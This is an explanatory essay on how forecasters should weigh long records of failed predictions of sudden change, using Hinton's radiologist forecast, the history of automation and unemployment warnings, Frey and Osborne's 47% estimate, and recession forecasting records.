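# How forecasters should weigh a long record of failed predictions of sudden change

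## What does it mean for a prediction of sudden change to fail?

Most forecasts of technology and the economy extend a recent trend, but some forecasters predict a *discontinuity*, a change much larger or faster than extrapolating the previous trend would give. Examples include a stock-market crash and the rapid collapse of an occupation. A *discontinuity prediction* is a forecast that such a change will happen, usually by some date. For about two centuries, people have predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment and that a financial crash was near. Most of these predictions failed, though crashes do happen. People now make similar predictions about artificial intelligence, and a forecaster has to weigh the record of failures against the argument that conditions are different this time. How much the record should count depends partly on what kind of failures it contains.

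### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, in Chicago Booth Review, quotes more of the passage, in which Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

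Hinton had made two claims. The first, that AI would read scans better than doctors, is a *capability forecast*, a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. The second, that hospitals would need no new radiologists, is an *effect forecast*, a forecast of what AI will do to jobs, output or society. Hinton never stated the effect forecast outright, but his advice makes no sense without it. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, makes a similar distinction. He argues that the prediction about diagnosis fell within Hinton's expertise, while the advice about training depended on many things that did not. Gans also admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling at the time.

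The capability arrived piecemeal. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* begins with CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But CheXNet did one task on one kind of image, as did most of the products that followed. When Mousa wrote in September 2025, a radiologist who wanted AI help with a day's work would still have had to switch between dozens of them. A year later, Alibaba's research institute and a Chinese university hospital published *RADAR* in *Science*. Their model was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and doctors' reports on them, and it covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that, on scans from 300 patients, the model's average performance beat 23 of 26 radiologists, and only three senior ones did slightly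 better. The comparison covered only the abdomen, and the radiologists worked without the patient histories they would normally consult.

General-purpose chatbots have improved even faster. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested doctors and five leading models on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Within three months, a newer model had scored higher than the trainees. On a second edition with 200 cases, the strongest models nearly matched the radiologists' share of correct answers, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

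Demand for radiologists, meanwhile, rose. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers had 7,469 open postings, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

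Despite these figures, AI may have slowed the growth in demand for radiologists, because an aging population and wider health insurance coverage could have hidden its effect. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the job task by task, projects that the need for radiologists will keep growing over the next five years, but more slowly because of AI. Even so, a student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a secure and very well-paid career.

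### Why the capability did not bring the effect

Mousa gives three reasons, and some have held up better than others. One was that models did worse in hospitals than on tests. Accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that had not supplied the training data, and of the models whose makers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital. This is a limitation of the technology, which is improving. The *RADAR* team, for example, tested its model at multiple centers.

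The other two reasons would hold even for a perfect reader of scans. Software that works without a physician has to clear a much higher regulatory bar in the United States than software that assists one, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programs, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one. Then there is the rest of the job. A 2012 study that followed radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The remainder went on supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching, among other things. (Three hospitals is a small sample, and radiologists who read scans remotely probably spend far more of their day on images.)

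Doctors also order more scans when reading them takes less work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a Vancouver hospital found that its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. Nobody lost a job as a result. Doctors ordered more scans, and American use of imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

### Four ways to be wrong

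Did Hinton's prediction fail, then? Most people who retell the story take it for granted, but the word covers at least four different things.

A prediction can fail because the event never happens. His advice assumed that radiologists would lose their work, and they have not, so the prediction has failed for anyone who started training in 2016. Whether it has failed for the profession as a whole is less clear, because a forecast can only fail in this way if it has a deadline.

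A prediction can also fail because the event comes late. Hinton defends his prediction this way. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a case about the capability. If the test is a single system that reads a wide range of scans about as well as specialists, his five-year estimate was too short and his ten-year estimate was close.

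A forecaster can also be right that a capability will arrive but wrong about its effect. This is the best description of the radiology case, and anyone who counts it as a failed AI forecast will draw the wrong lesson about AI. A forecaster who concluded from radiologists' pay that deep learning could not read scans would have been badly surprised by 2026.

Finally, a forecaster may be overconfident about something that was possible. If Hinton had given a one-in-three chance that AI would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, he would deserve little blame when it didn't. Instead, he called it "completely obvious". His mistake was to claim that certainty, and it would have been a mistake even if the prediction had come true by luck.

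### The forecaster's vocabulary

Suppose a forecaster in 2016 had collected 20 earlier technologies that each automated a large part of a medical specialty's work, and had found that the specialty shrank within ten years in two of the cases. (The numbers are invented.) The 20 cases are the *reference class*, the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the one at hand. The *base rate* is how often the event happened among them, here 10%. A forecaster who uses only the base rate, and so gives radiology a 10% chance of shrinking within ten years, takes the *outside view*. Hinton took the *inside view*, which means reasoning from the details of the case. He argued that a machine can learn from far more scans than any doctor will see in a lifetime.

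A *structural argument* is the claim that the mechanism behind past outcomes has changed, so the past record is a poor guide to the future. For example, someone might argue that earlier machines only produced images for people to interpret, while deep learning interprets the images itself.

The *hazard* is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the specialty has a steady 2% chance each year of starting to shrink, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without doing so. A quiet decade is therefore likely even when the danger is real. *Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

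### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If we read "completely obvious" as 90%, we can score Hinton's capability forecast at its earlier date, 2021. AI did not read scans better than radiologists across the board by then, so the outcome is 0 and the Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A colleague who had said 10% would have scored (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 whether or not the event happened.

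The score squares the error so that forecasters gain nothing on average by raising a forecast for drama or lowering it for safety. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the average score over many such events is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 90% averages 0.73 and one who says 10% averages 0.09.

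On a single event, though, the score mixes skill and luck. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, and when it does, the sober forecaster gets the 0.81. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, and it is separate from knowing a lot. The second edition of the radiology exam tested both. Its designers asked for a confidence rating with each answer, deducted points for confident errors and let the reader say "I don't know" without penalty. Under those rules the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 AI models scored 758, although the gap in plain accuracy had almost closed. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Two economists who know equally much about crashes could also score differently because one is better calibrated.

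### Two questions for one record

People use a record of failed predictions to judge how likely the event is and how far to trust the people who predict it, and they often confuse the two questions.

An estimate of how likely an event is should depend on how many times it could have happened and did not, rather than on how many people predicted it. If ten commentators warn of a crash in the same year and no crash comes, ten predictions have failed, but only one year has passed without a crash. A long list of failed warnings can therefore provide little evidence about the likelihood of a crash. We can use probability theory to work out how much each year without a crash should lower the estimate, and it is often less than people expect.

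How much to trust a forecaster depends on his predictions and how confident he was in them. A man who has predicted a crash every year for 20 years, at 90% each time, has a terrible Brier score, and his next prediction should not change anyone's estimate. But his failed predictions don't make a crash next year less likely than if he had said nothing.

How much to trust a forecaster also depends on the subject. Hinton's record on radiology suggests taking him seriously on what deep learning will be able to do, with some allowance for his expecting it too soon, but deferring to him much less on hospital staffing. His prediction became famous because the effect he predicted did not follow, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how often such predictions fail.

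Gans draws a bolder conclusion from the case. Observers had called radiology the canary in the coal mine, meaning that if AI took any jobs, it would take radiologists' first. He argues that because radiologists still have work, we should be more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. That inference is reasonable only as far as other jobs share radiology's protections, and few occupations have a public insurer that requires a human signature. Mousa herself points to content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, draw a more modest lesson, that the case should make people humble about predicting which jobs AI will erase. They also suspect that AI is absorbing the routine work on which beginners used to learn, though they offer no figures.

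### The disagreement

The dispute matters now because people are making new predictions of sudden change. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. More recently, he has said that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

One side answers that the same warning has always been wrong. Every generation had a persuasive account of why its machines were different, but the economy absorbed them, for reasons economists have since worked out in some detail. A persuasive account is therefore weak evidence that the latest warning is right. A radiologist in 2016 who ignored neural networks and remembered only that digital imaging had brought her more work would have forecast her own future better than Hinton did.

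The other side says that past failures prove little if the cause has changed. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people the rest. A machine that could do the rest as well would be a different kind of cause, and the old record would no longer apply. Radiology also has an example that supports this side. In the 1990s companies developed software to help doctors find breast cancer on mammograms. It did well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But at seven clinics that adopted it, doctors ordered 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer, and in 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for it. A forecaster who relied on that record would have expected little from the next generation of such software.

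Then researchers at Lund University in Sweden ran a randomized trial of modern AI in breast screening with 105,934 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI increased detected cancers by 29% and cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the rate of cancers that surface between screenings, which are the ones a bad system would miss, as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The old record was a poor guide to these results because the software had changed.

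Taken to its limit, the argument from past failures would rule out anything that has not happened before, and some things do happen for the first time. The argument that the cause has changed also has a limit, because anyone who made a failed prediction could have used it. In 2016, Hinton had a sound structural argument that a machine that learns from examples would come to read scans as well as doctors do, but he had no comparable argument about insurers, regulators or the other two-thirds of a radiologist's day.

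## What does the record of predictions of mass unemployment show?

People who say that warnings about machines taking jobs always fail usually have a list of examples in mind, often starting with a knitting machine. The forecasters on that list made quite different claims. Few gave a date, and several predicted something much milder than mass unemployment.

### Knitting frames, Luddites and Ricardo

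In 1589 the English inventor William Lee built a machine that knitted stockings, and rented a building in London to show it to Queen Elizabeth I. She refused him a patent, reportedly because the machine would take away her poor subjects' work and make beggars of them (quoted at second hand in Frey and Osborne, *The Future of Employment*, 2013). Frey and Osborne think she was probably voicing the fears of the hosiers' guilds, the craftsmen's associations that controlled the trade. The guilds opposed the machine so fiercely that Lee left the country. Knitting frames spread anyway, and working one at home became a trade that lasted until factories wiped out the frame knitters' workshops after 1815.

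The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Their name now stands for the belief that machines destroy jobs, but Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, find that belief in only part of the movement. The Nottingham rioters cared more about low wages and working practices, and in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who finished cloth by hand, clearly set out to slow mechanization. Workers' leaders of the period also complained about long hours in the mills, which seems inconsistent with a fear that the mills would leave them without work.

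David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, is a better test case because he wrote down his reasoning and then changed his mind. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. He had reasoned that machines made goods cheaper and that people's desire for goods other than food has no obvious limit, so employers would need as many workers as before. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* that withdrew this conclusion as far as workers were concerned. He now thought that machinery often seriously harmed them and could leave part of the population without work.

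Ricardo's new argument assumed that employers pay wages out of a limited fund of capital. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mill owner has £10,000 a year for wages and spends £3,000 of it on a machine. Only £7,000 remains for wages, so some workers lose their jobs even if the machine makes the owner richer. Ricardo thought this would happen only under rather special conditions. In the long run, he expected higher productivity to lead to more saving, and more saving to more demand for labor. He described job losses as a possibility and gave no date for them.

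### Keynes and the Depression

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes wrote an essay about what he called technological unemployment, which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. Frey and Osborne cite the essay as a prediction that such unemployment would be widespread. Mokyr and colleagues read it as optimistic, and the text better supports their reading. Keynes compared the unemployment of his time to growing pains. He expected that in a century people's main problem would be how to fill their leisure, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy their need to work.

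An existing trend supported his prediction. The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and if it had kept falling by the same number of hours each year, it would have reached about 25 by 2015. Hours kept falling, but more slowly. In the rich Western economies, the average employee worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. The 1998 figure averages 29 hours a week over a full year.

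Others in the Depression were gloomier. The American labor economist Ewan Clague, who later ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote in 1935 that machines were displacing workers faster than the economy could take them back. He expected the surplus of older workers to disappear through old age and death. Edna Lonigan of the Department of Labor answered in 1939 that machines had little to do with unemployment, and blamed a price system that was failing to create new jobs. American unemployment fell below 2% during the Second World War although the machines were still there, which supports her view.

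### The automation scare of the 1960s

In February 1962 President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade. Unemployment had averaged 6.7% the year before. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, arguing that computers joined to self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labor. They wrote that the government should guarantee everyone an income because jobs could no longer distribute it.

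The same year, Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. Its members blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak demand. They saw no sharp break in the pace of technical progress and thought one unlikely in the next decade. The commission was right. Unemployment averaged 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, though a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped lower it.

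The memorandum's signatories had a point about disruption. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), the share of employment shifting between industries or occupations in the mid-twentieth century was at times more than twice what it is now. But wages were rising, and many people remember the period fondly.

In the next wave of warnings, Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book included a quote, which he endorsed, from a union leader who expected that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labor force could produce everything people needed. That deadline passed in 2025, and in 2026 the share of working-age people with a job across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was at a record high.

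Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation became the best-known figure in the debate.

| Year | Who | What they expected | By when | How sure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1589 | Elizabeth I | Knitting machines would make beggars of hand-knitters | No date | No doubt expressed | Frame knitting became a trade |
| 1811–16 | Luddites | Mostly worse pay and conditions; in Yorkshire, loss of the trade | No date | Enough to risk execution | Craft trades collapsed; total employment grew |
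| 1821 | Ricardo | Machinery often harms workers and can leave some without work | No date | Sure it could happen, under special conditions | Factories wiped out handloom weaving; total employment grew |
| 1930 | Keynes | Temporary unemployment, then very short working weeks | About a century | Confident | Hours fell more slowly than he expected |
| 1935 | Clague | Displacement would keep outrunning rehiring | No date | Firm | Full employment in wartime |
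| 1962 | Kennedy | Automation would make full employment hard to keep | The 1960s | Called it the major domestic challenge | Unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969 |
| 1964 | *Triple Revolution* signatories | Production would need ever less human labor | No date | Firm | Employment grew |
| 1966 | National commission | Jobs would go, but work would not run out | The next decade | Firm | Employment grew |
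| 1995 | Union leader quoted by Rifkin | 2% of the labor force could produce everything | 2025 | Firm | Record employment rates in rich countries |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | Computers could do 47% of American jobs | "Perhaps a decade or two" | A probability for each occupation | Jobs they rated risky grew more slowly |

Only the union leader predicted something like the end of work by a date that has passed. Most of the others can defend their predictions as Hinton defended his about radiologists, by saying they were right about the direction and wrong only about the timing.

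### What the 47% meant

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, asked which occupations computers could take over. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of each occupation's tasks and skills. For each of 70 occupations, they and a group of machine-learning researchers considered whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data. They answered yes for 37, including accountants, loan officers and taxi drivers, and no for the rest, including surgeons, clergy and waiters.

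To cover the remaining occupations, they chose nine O\*NET ratings of abilities they thought would be hard to automate. Finger dexterity, for example, stood for perception and manipulation, originality for creative intelligence, and persuasion for social intelligence. They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that learns from labeled examples, to use these ratings to estimate the probability that an occupation is automatable. When they trained the model on half of the 70 labeled occupations and tested it on the other half, it ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89% of the time.

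Finally, they applied the model to 702 occupations and labelled those with a probability of at least 0.7 "high risk". These occupations had 47% of American employment in 2010. The figure is the share of workers in occupations that, according to the model, computers could probably take over completely. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. The 47% is therefore a capability forecast, though most people who quoted it took it for an effect forecast.

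Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for that. They wrote in the same paper that high-probability occupations were likely to give way to computers "relatively soon", and they defined jobs at risk as those that firms could automate "perhaps over the next decade or two". Five years later, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had not addressed pace. Yet Frey also told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The paper is best read as a forecast of what computers would be able to do, with a loose deadline between 2023 and 2033.

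The method has problems even as a capability forecast. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, object that it rests on the experts' subjective yes-or-no answers, which they seem to have given with little information about the jobs. Accountants, for instance, interview staff and interpret what they find, and it is hard to see why the experts thought a computer of 2013 could do all of this. The 89% measures only how well the model reproduced the experts' answers. The cut-off Frey and Osborne chose for high risk is also arbitrary. At 0.5, about 64% of jobs would have been at high risk, and at 0.9, only 31%. Most awkwardly, the model gave occupations that need more dexterity a higher probability of automation, although dexterity was supposed to make jobs harder to automate.

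Other researchers reworked the Oxford labels with survey data on individual workers and got far smaller numbers. A group in Mannheim put the share of American jobs at risk at 9%, and the OECD put it at 14% across its member countries. Osborne and Frey replied that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be safer from self-driving taxis than a man doing the same job. Coelli and Borland, though critics of the Oxford study, partly agree with Osborne and Frey, tracing most of the gap between 47% and 9% to the survey's coarse occupational groups.

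Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast, which some people cite only as an example of hype, was too cautious about writers and editors. It treated creative and social work as unlikely to be automated in the next decades, and gave writers a 3.8% probability of automation and editors 5.5%. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), uses a newer measure based on what people successfully do with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Writers and editors are both among the 40 occupations that score highest on it.

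### How the forecast did against employment

Coelli and Borland compared the Oxford probabilities with employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The relation was clearer when they used the exact probabilities instead of a cut-off for high risk. Employment in an occupation rated certain to be automatable grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one rated impossible to automate.

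The forecast contained information, but economists already had most of it. A scheme from 2003 sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. Once Coelli and Borland took those categories into account, the Oxford probabilities added nothing they could distinguish from noise. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1% over the five years, and the other groups by 11% to 12%. Some ratings were also far off. Frey and Osborne had rated personal care aides as high risk, for example, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

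In *Oops* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, treats the 47% as a forecast that technology would probably eliminate those jobs within 20 years, which is more than Frey and Osborne claimed. It compares that forecast with the 16 million jobs that the American economy had added since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, had grown by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, had fallen by 8.9%. Across occupations, the correlation between risk score and job loss was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job loss.

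Broady and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2024, as generative AI was arriving, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. Their sample covers only 70 occupations, drawn from lists of the jobs that suit a chatbot best and worst, and the pandemic disrupted the whole period. The averages also count every occupation equally, regardless of size. Employment of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne had rated 98% likely to be automatable, rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would have fallen by about 6%. These results are consistent with a forecast that ranked jobs somewhat better than chance, but they provide little evidence about AI, since employment rose by 4% in the occupations most exposed to the chatbot.

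Firms can leave a job to people long after a machine could do it, so none of these comparisons can refute the 47% as originally defined. The economists Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson came closer to testing capability by using experts' reports on how automated each job was. Their paper, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), found that vulnerability scores, along with pay and employment, helped to predict those reports for 832 American job types between 1999 and 2019. But Hanson explains in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, that the kinds of jobs that became more automated did not change over the 20 years. He and Scholl would have expected a change if a new kind of automation had arrived in that period.

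### What the warnings got right

The handloom weavers are the best evidence for the pessimists. Spinning machines helped them at first by making yarn cheap, as the MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts. Then factories adopted the power loom. Real wages for handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Over a few decades, several hundred thousand skilled artisans lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in more dangerous conditions. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think this collapse probably changed Ricardo's mind.

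Similar losses continue on a smaller scale. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of American switchboard operators fell by 47%, telemarketers by 51% and telephone operators by 17%, according to Broady and colleagues. Frey and Osborne had given all three a probability of automation of at least 0.96. For 1850 to 2010, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019) compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks. They found that inventions related to an occupation were mostly associated with lower wages and employment for the people already working in it. Hanson reports no such relation between automation and pay or employment for 1999 to 2019, but he and Scholl measured automation differently and over a much shorter period.

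The evidence is less clear on whether British workers as a whole lost out. Robert Allen, an economic historian, estimates that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, and that wages began to keep pace only after about 1850. Charles Feinstein found that real wages rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, but Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson thought real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850.

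The Economist argues that machines were not to blame for the slow growth in wages. It says wages had risen no faster in the half-century before, and it blames expensive food, the result of war and tariffs on imported grain. Wages look much better when The Economist adjusts them by the price of everything Britain produced instead of by consumer prices. That is a reasonable defense of the machines, but workers still had to buy food at consumer prices. Mokyr and colleagues think the problem of technological unemployment was largely exaggerated, but they accept that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

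### Why total employment held up

Between 1760 and 1860 the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million. Population growth accounts for much of the rise, but the additional workers still had to find jobs, and unemployment generally stayed modest.

Ricardo's early reasoning explains part of this. When a machine halves both the labor needed for a yard of cloth and its price, the trade needs more workers if people buy more than twice as much cloth and fewer if they buy less than that. Economists measure how strongly sales respond to price by the elasticity of demand, ε. If the price falls in proportion to *a*, the labor needed per yard, sales are proportional to *a*^(−ε) and employment to *a*^(1−ε). Halving *a* raises employment by 41% when ε is 1.5 and cuts it by 29% when ε is 0.5.

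Demand for food is the standard example of low elasticity because, as Ricardo noted, people can eat only so much. More than 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and less than 2% are now. Demand for medical imaging was highly elastic when hospitals went digital, so radiologists kept their jobs. Even where demand for the cheaper product is limited, buyers spend the money they save on things that other people make.

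New kinds of work also appear. Mokyr and colleagues emphasize that the machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited range of human activities, while factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Economists of the time largely missed this because they could not count jobs in industries that did not yet exist.

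Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo formalized the idea in 2019. They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. When a machine takes over a task, people lose it, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *displacement effect*. When a new task appears that people do better than machines, people's share of the tasks rises again, which is the *reinstatement effect*. Total spending on labor equals output multiplied by labor's share of it. If automation cuts labor's share from 60% to 50%, output has to grow by 20% to keep total pay where it was. If new tasks bring the share back up to 55%, growth of 9% is enough. (The shares are invented.)

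This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that new tasks will appear. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks or enough extra hiring in related industries, and that even then workers need the power to claim a share of the gains. The economist David Autor suggested in 2022 that digital technology may be creating new tasks more slowly than earlier technologies did. The argument that conditions have changed depends mainly on whether new tasks will still make up for the work that AI automates.

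Slow adoption also helped prevent mass unemployment. James Watt improved the steam engine between the 1760s and the 1780s, but in 1830 Britain's steam engines together supplied only about 160,000 horsepower, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. The first assembly line on record dates from 1804, but manufacturers did not use the method widely until late in the century. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, found that since 1300 output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year for long.

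The speed matters because an occupation can shrink without layoffs if workers retire fast enough and nobody new joins. If careers last 40 years and workers are evenly spread by age, 2.5% of them retire each year. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from about 40% to 2% between 1900 and 2018, or about 2.5% a year, which is roughly the rate at which farmers retired or died. The number of switchboard operators, however, has been falling by about 12% a year. Losses are also worse in some years than these averages suggest, because firms tend to cut jobs in recessions. Almost all the routine jobs America lost went in downturns.

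### How forecasts get onto the list

The usual list of failed predictions of mass unemployment leaves out most of the people who thought carefully about machines and jobs. In 1767 Sir James Steuart wrote that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly, and that even then the harm would be temporary and the gain lasting. In 1830 the economist John Ramsay McCulloch wrote that better machinery sometimes forced workmen to change jobs but most commonly increased the demand for labor. Nassau Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, published the same year, allowed only two cases in which machines could lower general wages, one of which came from Ricardo. By the early twentieth century most economists agreed that machines displaced some workers for a time but left workers as a whole better off.

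Some forecasts of job loss were right. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would take over routine, rule-based work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a similar conclusion from case studies. Jobs heavy in routine tasks did decline after 1980. Osborne and Frey cite both forecasts with approval and note that neither came with a timeline. Such forecasts are rarely counted in the record because hardly anyone keeps a list of successful predictions.

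Many of the warnings people remember came in bad economic times. Mokyr and colleagues observe that anxiety about technology has often risen when growth was weak. Clague wrote during the Depression, Kennedy spoke a year after a recession, and Frey and Osborne published when American unemployment was still above 7%. Unusually high unemployment tends to fall as the economy recovers, so a warning made at such a time will usually look mistaken a few years later, however well its author understood the technology.

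Reassuring forecasts can also fail, and collectors rarely record those failures either. Ricardo's 1819 statement to Parliament failed, at least for the weavers, whose wages had already collapsed. Anyone who judges the forecasts only by total employment will count his optimism as a success and his change of mind as a mistake.

The base rate a forecaster takes from this history depends on which event they count. The Economist finds no case in which new technology spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. But the pay or numbers of a single occupation have collapsed many times, and the people who warned of it often worked in that occupation.

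## What do financial crises teach about warnings that usually prove false?

In 1966 the American economist Paul Samuelson joked that falls in share prices had correctly predicted nine of the last five recessions. People still quote him to dismiss forecasts of a downturn. Recessions and financial crises keep happening, unlike mass unemployment caused by machines, so a forecaster can count how many came with a warning and how many did not.

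A *false alarm* is a warning not followed by an event, and a *miss* is an event without a warning before it. Taken literally, Samuelson's joke describes five correct warnings, four false alarms and no misses. The economics profession "would kill for such accuracy", according to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019).

### Economists rarely predict a recession early

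In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), An, Jalles and Loungani checked private economists' average growth forecasts, taken at several dates, for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. By April of the year before, economists had predicted 5 of the 153 recessions, and their forecasts for the recession years averaged about 3% growth.

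| Date of the forecast | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms | Share of recession forecasts that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

Economists had still missed 35 recessions as late as October. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better. Bloomberg News reports that Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting looked at 469 downturns since 1988 and found that the IMF had predicted four of them by the spring of the year before.

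Misses far outnumbered false alarms, the opposite of what the joke implies. The few early warnings were also informative, even though most were wrong. Eight of the 13 were false, but countries whose economists had by April predicted a recession had one 38% of the time, about three times the 12% rate for countries in general.

Economists miss so many slumps partly because data arrive late and economies turn abruptly. Loungani also suspects that incentives play a part, since economists have no money riding on their forecasts and a miss rarely ends a career. A lone forecaster who predicts a slump that never comes may suffer more than one who misses a slump along with everybody else. But economists also underestimate strong booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that poor information matters more than incentives.

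Lists of warnings about machines and jobs usually start from famous predictions, so they can show false alarms but not changes that forecasters missed. An and colleagues examined every country and year in their sample, so they could count misses too. Stock markets and television pundits produce too many warnings, but professional forecasters produce far too few, at least about recessions.

### "This time is different"

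In 2009 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *This Time Is Different*, a history of financial crises in 66 countries covering up to eight centuries. In their account, people dismissed warnings before one crisis after another by saying that this time was different. Before the debt crises of the 1980s, lenders to Latin America pointed to high commodity prices and to the skilled officials in the borrowing governments. Before the Asian crisis of 1997, investors pointed to the region's high saving and sound public budgets.

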